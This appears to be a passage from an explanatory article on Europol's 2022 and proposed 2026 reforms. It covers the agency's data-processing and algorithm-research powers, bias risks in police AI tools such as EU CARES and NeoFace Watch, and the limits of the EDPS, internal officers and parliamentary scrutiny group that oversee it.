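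The much broader proposal of 24 June 2026 would replace the 2016 Regulation and make Europol a hub for information, operations and police technology. Stanciuc reported that it would double the agency's staff, and critics put the budget at €3 billion. The Parliament and the Council must both agree before it becomes law, and they have not yet done so.

In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission writes that large-scale data processing and early involvement in complex cases are "no longer exceptional requirements but have become core features" of police cooperation. EDRi predicted something close to this in 2021, but it expected Europol to stretch the exception. Instead, Europol hardly used it, Member States complained that the data rules were too restrictive in practice, and the Commission proposed new ones.

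The Commission's own reviewers doubted whether it had shown the need for another Europol reform. In April 2026 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a draft assessment a positive opinion "with reservations". It wanted a much better analysis of the effects on fundamental rights, and an explanation of why Europol needed another reform with similar aims so soon after 2022. The Commission then had to revise the draft. EDRi had made a similar complaint about the previous reform.

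In July 2026, EDRi published *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight*, a statement by Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of human rights and privacy groups. The coalition says the proposed data rules would let Europol process data "indiscriminately regardless of whose data it is", and that what was exceptional in 2022 is "now normalised".

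The first claim goes too far if it means that the categories would disappear. The proposal, as published by the Council of the European Union, still has an annex setting out which data Europol may process about each category of person, much like the annex to the 2016 Regulation. But this offers limited reassurance, because the 2022 reform kept the 2016 annex and created exceptions to it.

The EDPS shares the coalition's main concern. In Opinion 18/2026, published in August, it warned that Europol could process data on people with no established link to an investigation and keep that data for an unspecified period, according to Eunews' *Europol* (2026). It called for robust safeguards and real oversight. An open-ended period would differ markedly from the current three-year maximum for pre-analysis.

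The coalition also objects to the "automatic and systematic upload" of national police data, according to Computer Weekly's *EU proposes tech backed expansion of Europol policing agency*. In milder but similar wording, the Commission wants information that national forces manage and exchange to be "systematically" available to Europol, and expects this to make the use of information more automated. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) describes the result as "unprecedented access" to data on current and potential cross-border investigations.

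Sharing data by default could matter more than any change to the categories. At present, someone in a national force decides whether to send Europol each dataset, and more than 99% of deliveries arrive already sorted. If national systems shared their contents by default, Europol would receive more data that nobody had chosen to send for a particular case. The unsorted share could also rise, because national forces only have to categorise people as far as possible.

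## Why does she object to Europol developing algorithms, and who can check the agency?

Europol can also use the police data it receives for investigations to build software. It was already doing so before the 2022 reform. In 2020 the EDPS objected that Europol was testing and developing algorithms without a clear legal basis, as EDRi noted in its position paper. The research power then provided that basis. In the 2021 article to which Berthélémy contributed, EDRi argued that algorithms trained by Europol "will likely perpetuate pre-existing police biases", because the data come from forces with a history of discriminatory policing. It also objected that the bodies overseeing Europol were too weak to catch such problems.

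### How a research project runs

The European Commission's 2025 evaluation describes Europol's first completed project, a tool for making speech easier to hear in operational recordings full of road noise. National police forces had requested it from Europol's Innovation Lab, the agency's unit for new police technology.

Before a project like this starts, staff assess the risks to the people in the data, the police forces that supplied the recordings give their consent, and the Executive Director approves the project after consulting the Data Protection Officer and the Fundamental Rights Officer.

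Europol completed ODIN, the isolated environment for this work, in 2023. In the audio project, developers compared algorithms there, and a person judged the quality of the output. The developers must erase their copy of the data at the end, but they keep the software. If a prototype works, Europol can offer it to national forces through its Tool Repository.

### How old policing shapes a new algorithm

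A hypothetical example shows how bias could enter an algorithm. Suppose that 2% of adults deal drugs in each of two districts, Northside and Southside. Police search 1,000 people in Northside and find 20 dealers, then search 200 in Southside and find 4. They send Europol the files on those 24 dealers, but nothing on the 1,176 people they searched and let go. Five-sixths of the dealers in the files live in Northside, so an algorithm trained on them could treat a Northside address as a warning sign, even though people there are no more likely to deal drugs than people in Southside.

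If police then searched Northside even more often, they would find more dealers there and send Europol more files from the area. EDRi feared this kind of loop, in which national policing shapes Europol's analysis and the analysis then skews national policing. It complained that nobody knew how strong the effect was.

The ban on using research data against the people it describes would not solve this. In the same invented case, the training files include a Northside plumber who often rang one of the dealers. The ban stops Europol from using the project to take action against him. A year later, a national force runs the tool on another phone, and it flags a Northside electrician with a similar pattern of calls. The ban doesn't protect the electrician, because his data were never in the project. Erasing the training copy doesn't help him either, because the algorithm retains the pattern.

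Europol could reduce the bias by adding data on the 1,176 people whom police let go, and the reform allows it to use data on people with no link to crime for research. But it may then have to hold more data on innocent people, which is Berthélémy's other complaint. If a rule kept those people out of its systems, the algorithm might be more biased. Europol can avoid this trade-off by not building tools that use such records to predict who is a criminal.

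Developers can remove the names from a copied phone log to anonymise it, but Europol may still hold the original in its operational systems. Anyone with access to both could recover the names by matching the times and lengths of the calls. Isolating the copy and restricting access make this harder, but the data are not anonymous as long as Europol can recover the names.

### Will Europol use whatever it builds?

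In its *Comment on proposed extensive data processing powers for Europol* (2021), the Meijers Committee expected that once Europol had developed powerful algorithms, someone would argue that police should be able to use them "simply because they are available". It observed that the Commission had justified the bulk data powers in the same way, by pointing out that police already had large datasets.

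The law separates permission to develop a tool from permission to deploy it, but there is some evidence of the pressure the Committee expected. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, a 2025 investigation that drew on internal documents, describes a 2022 meeting between Europol and a senior Commission official. The EU was then debating whether to make companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Europol suggested that the same technology could look for other content and, according to the minutes, said that "all data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement". Europol did not yet have this technology, so the pressure to widen a tool's use can begin before anyone has built it.

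The Meijers Committee also wanted research to use any personal data only when strictly necessary. It cited an EU Court of Justice opinion on air passenger data, which required strict necessity when authorities used the data to check or define their automated models. The legislators expressly adopted that standard for sensitive data.

### The case for training on real data

The European Commission counters in its 2025 evaluation that developers need high-quality datasets to test whether police technology works, and that unreliable or biased data lead to bad technology. One Member State added that shared development gives every country, including those with little technical capacity, access to new tools within a common EU legal framework.

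In its position paper, EDRi dismissed as distractions both "de-biasing" and "technological sovereignty", the argument that Europe should build its own technology and depend less on foreign suppliers. EDRi objected that the Commission treated discrimination as a side effect to mitigate, when its cause was how police choose whom to stop, search and record. A European algorithm trained on European police files would still reflect those choices.

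Which side is right depends on the tool. Software that removes road noise should work better if developers test it on real roadside recordings, and they can check the result by listening. It may still work less well for some accents, but developers can measure that and try to correct it. Real data is less helpful for a tool that predicts who is a drug dealer, because police records largely show who was caught, not who deals drugs. More data of the same kind would not correct the error in the Northside example.

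### What Europol has built so far

Europol has produced little with its research power. By mid-2025 it had completed only the audio tool and was consulting its two internal officers on three more projects: a detector for deepfake faces, a detector for synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and a translation model for a rare language. The European Commission concluded that it was too early to evaluate the power. None of the four tools predicts who will commit a crime, so they don't show whether EDRi's main fear is justified.

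Europol's full AI programme is much larger, because it also includes tools that the agency buys or builds for daily operations. Computer Weekly obtained a 2023 internal roadmap that listed 25 potential models, including some to work out where a photo was taken and to extract biometric features. In February 2025, Executive Director Catherine De Bolle told lawmakers that Europol had sent the EDPS ten data protection impact assessments, three of them for new models.

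In 2021 Europol planned seven machine-learning models to reduce the number of EncroChat messages that analysts had to read. It resisted consulting the EDPS, arguing that the models posed no specific new risks. The EDPS opened the procedure anyway and sent ten inspectors to The Hague that September. They found almost no records of how Europol had monitored the training, and Europol had not considered the risk of bias. Europol never used the models in operations. The episode is a good argument for strict project rules, but it came before the research power, so it cannot show whether the current rules work.

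In October 2023 Europol launched EU CARES, a system that downloads reports of suspected child sexual abuse material from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, checks them against Europol's data and forwards them to national police. Computer Weekly calls it Europol's first in-house AI model, but the European Commission describes it as a technical gateway, and downloading, matching and forwarding need not involve machine learning. The risks are much the same whether or not it uses AI. Europol warned in its own assessment that wrong reports or false matches could lead to someone being wrongly identified as an owner or distributor of abuse material, and the EDPS found that Europol had "failed to fully assess the risks". Europol then agreed to mark doubtful data as unconfirmed and to improve how it removes withdrawn reports.

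EU CARES handled 605,316 reports in 2024, or about 1,650 a day. Germany's federal police, who receive NCMEC reports directly, judged 48.3% of the 205,728 they received that year irrelevant under criminal law. This suggests that much of what enters EU CARES concerns people who have committed no crime. But it is not an error rate for EU CARES, because Europol did not process the German reports, and a report may be irrelevant only because American companies flag material that is legal in Germany.

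Europol also bought NeoFace Watch, a facial recognition system made by the Japanese company NEC, for its work on child sexual exploitation. The EDPS warned that the system might be less accurate on children's faces, and Europol excluded children under 12. Europol had justified its choice with two studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but one of them had not used images from the internet or video surveillance, which Europol would search. A related NIST report recorded error rates of up to 38% for NEC's algorithm on poorly lit photos. NEC replied that its product ranked as the most accurate in the world in NIST's latest tests, and that a British laboratory had found no false identifications in typical live use. The Commission's argument for testing on real data is persuasive here, because results from other kinds of photo are a poor guide to how well the system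 works on Europol's.

Europol told Computer Weekly that its use of personal data is tightly supervised and that human experts check any AI output before using it in analysis. That check matters most when the output points to a person. It is harder to do at the scale of EU CARES, which Europol automated because staff could no longer process the reports by hand.

### Who can stop a project?

Europol's Executive Director can refuse to authorise a research project, and a police force can keep its own data out by refusing or withdrawing consent. Both have an interest in getting the tool. Four other bodies are supposed to look at it more critically:

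| Body | What it can see | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Officer, inside Europol | The project file and Europol's data systems | No, it advises |
| Fundamental Rights Officer, inside Europol | The project file | No, it advises |
| EDPS | Notice of each project, all operational data and, where it has grounds, Europol's premises | Yes, if the processing breaks data protection law |
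| JPSG | Europol's draft work programmes and the documents Europol gives it | No, it asks questions and makes recommendations |

Only the EDPS can stop a project against the Executive Director's wishes. It can ban processing, order Europol to delete data, and fine Europol for ignoring an order. But it can use these powers only if Europol breaches data protection law, so it cannot reject a lawful project merely because the tool seems unwise. It also has limited staff to supervise an agency with a growing number of models.

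The Fundamental Rights Officer has a wider remit but far less power. In many reports on AI tools, the officer admits that "no tools exist for the fundamental rights assessment of tools using artificial intelligence". The officer found that NeoFace Watch risked false positives that could harm a suspect's right to a fair trial, but cleared it and advised Europol to disclose its use in cross-border cases. That opinion is dated November 2024, a month after Europol signed the contract. Bárbara Simão of Article 19, a human rights organisation, reviewed several of these reports for Computer Weekly and called the role "institutionally weak".

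Members of the JPSG depend on what Europol chooses to tell them. According to the article to which Berthélémy contributed, they took months to discover that Europol was analysing counter-terrorism data with software from Palantir, an American data analytics company. When they later asked for a detailed report on the AI programme, Europol sent four pages of general description with no substantive information about the systems. Yet Europol has told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, that JPSG scrutiny already largely ensures its accountability.

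### Did Europol's own warning show that oversight had failed?

Europol reported its own data problems before either of its watchdogs, the EDPS and the JPSG, had found them. In the 2021 article, EDRi took this as a sign of their "weak capacity".

One could also argue that internal control worked, because Europol's own Data Protection Officer raised the warning and it reached the EDPS about six weeks later. The EDPS also told the JPSG in February 2022 that it had never accused Europol of deliberately breaking the law, and that they disagreed about how to interpret the Regulation. If reporting itself damages an agency's reputation, the agency could be less willing to do so again.

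But the Computer Forensic Network had been running since 2012, so internal control took seven years to produce that warning. The EDPS also says that nobody told it about the "Pressure Cooker" during the inquiry. This supports Berthélémy's view that outside supervisors depend too much on what Europol discloses. The EncroChat inspection, three months after the article, is evidence against that view, since the EDPS acted despite Europol's resistance. However, it could do so because it knew about the models, and its powers do not ensure that it learns of every system.

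### What EDRi wanted and what the law gave

EDRi did not want Europol to set research priorities or train algorithms at all. It called for elected bodies and representatives of affected groups, mainly marginalised communities, to have a guaranteed part in decisions about future police technology.

The adopted law gave parliamentarians a weaker role. Europol must consult the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group (JPSG) on its work programmes, and the JPSG may make recommendations, but Europol does not have to follow them. Binding recommendations would have let parliamentarians change a project as well as comment on it. The law also created a consultative forum that advises the JPSG on fundamental rights, but only when the JPSG asks.

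The public also can't easily examine a project. Europol refuses to publish its impact assessments because, it says, the details could help criminals. That may justify withholding how a detector works, but it is a poor reason to withhold everything, including Europol's conclusions about bias. The Ombudsman has repeatedly questioned Europol's explanations for keeping documents secret, and five complaints from the journalists were pending when Computer Weekly published its investigation.

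The EDPS also voiced concern about the reform's effects on data protection the day the law was officially published, Agence Europe reported in *European Data Protection Supervisor remains highly critical of Europol’s new rules*.

The 2022 reform also raised the level of risk at which Europol must consult the EDPS before starting a new kind of processing, from "specific risks" to a "high risk" to people. In 2021 Europol had to argue that its EncroChat models posed no specific risks, but today it would only have to argue that the risks were not high.

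### The 2026 proposals on supervision

According to the summary in the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation*, the 2026 proposal would improve both accountability and flexibility. Bellaert (2026) argues in *With greater power comes no extra accountability* that it expands Europol's powers without fixing existing gaps in accountability. For example, Europol and the host country would share responsibility for Europol staff working in new support offices in the Member States. Europol's Management Board would decide later how to divide that responsibility, so it is not yet clear who would answer for a mistake.

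Berthélémy said in July 2026 that the Commission was "rewarding Europol's misconduct". Her comment appears in a statement by the Protect Not Surveil coalition, published by EDRi. The coalition also says that Europol could begin sensitive processing without the EDPS's prior approval if Europol considered it urgent and necessary.

Much of this is already possible. Since 2022, Europol has been able to start urgent processing after consulting the EDPS, without waiting for its reply. The processing must be of substantial significance for Europol's work, and necessary to combat an immediate threat of crime or to protect someone's vital interests. Europol must then adjust the processing to take account of the EDPS's advice. How much the proposal changes depends on whether it keeps these conditions.

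The coalition also says that Europol could go ahead if the EDPS had not replied within two months. The shorter deadline would make little difference, since the EDPS currently has up to two and a half months. Allowing Europol to proceed without a reply would matter more, especially when the EDPS had too many requests to examine properly.

A third claim is that oversight powers would pass from the EDPS to Europol's own Data Protection Officer when Europol departs from its normal data rules. Under a parallel proposal to amend the general data protection law for EU bodies, circulated by the Council of the European Union on 25 June 2026, the EDPS would still have its main powers to ban processing, order deletion, inspect data and impose fines. The draft models these powers on those the EDPS has had over Europol since 2022 and extends them to other agencies.

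The coalition's concern remains valid on the narrower point of whether the EDPS would know what Europol is doing. Special rules in Europol's own regulation would take priority over the general law and could determine when Europol has to inform the EDPS. If only the Data Protection Officer learned of a departure from the rules, the EDPS would still have the power to stop it but might not know about it.

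The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) called for real oversight in response to the Europol proposal. Its separate *Opinion 17/2026* (2026) deals with the general law.

Some of the parallel proposal's smaller changes would help supervisors. It would forbid any alteration of the logs that record who used personal data, which addresses one of the weaknesses reviewers found in the Computer Forensic Network. Other changes would give supervisors and the public less information. Europol would have to report a data breach to the EDPS only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so, up from 72. It could also refuse a person's request to see their data if it could show that they were abusing the right of access for purposes other than data protection. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for these changes, which it considers largely technical.
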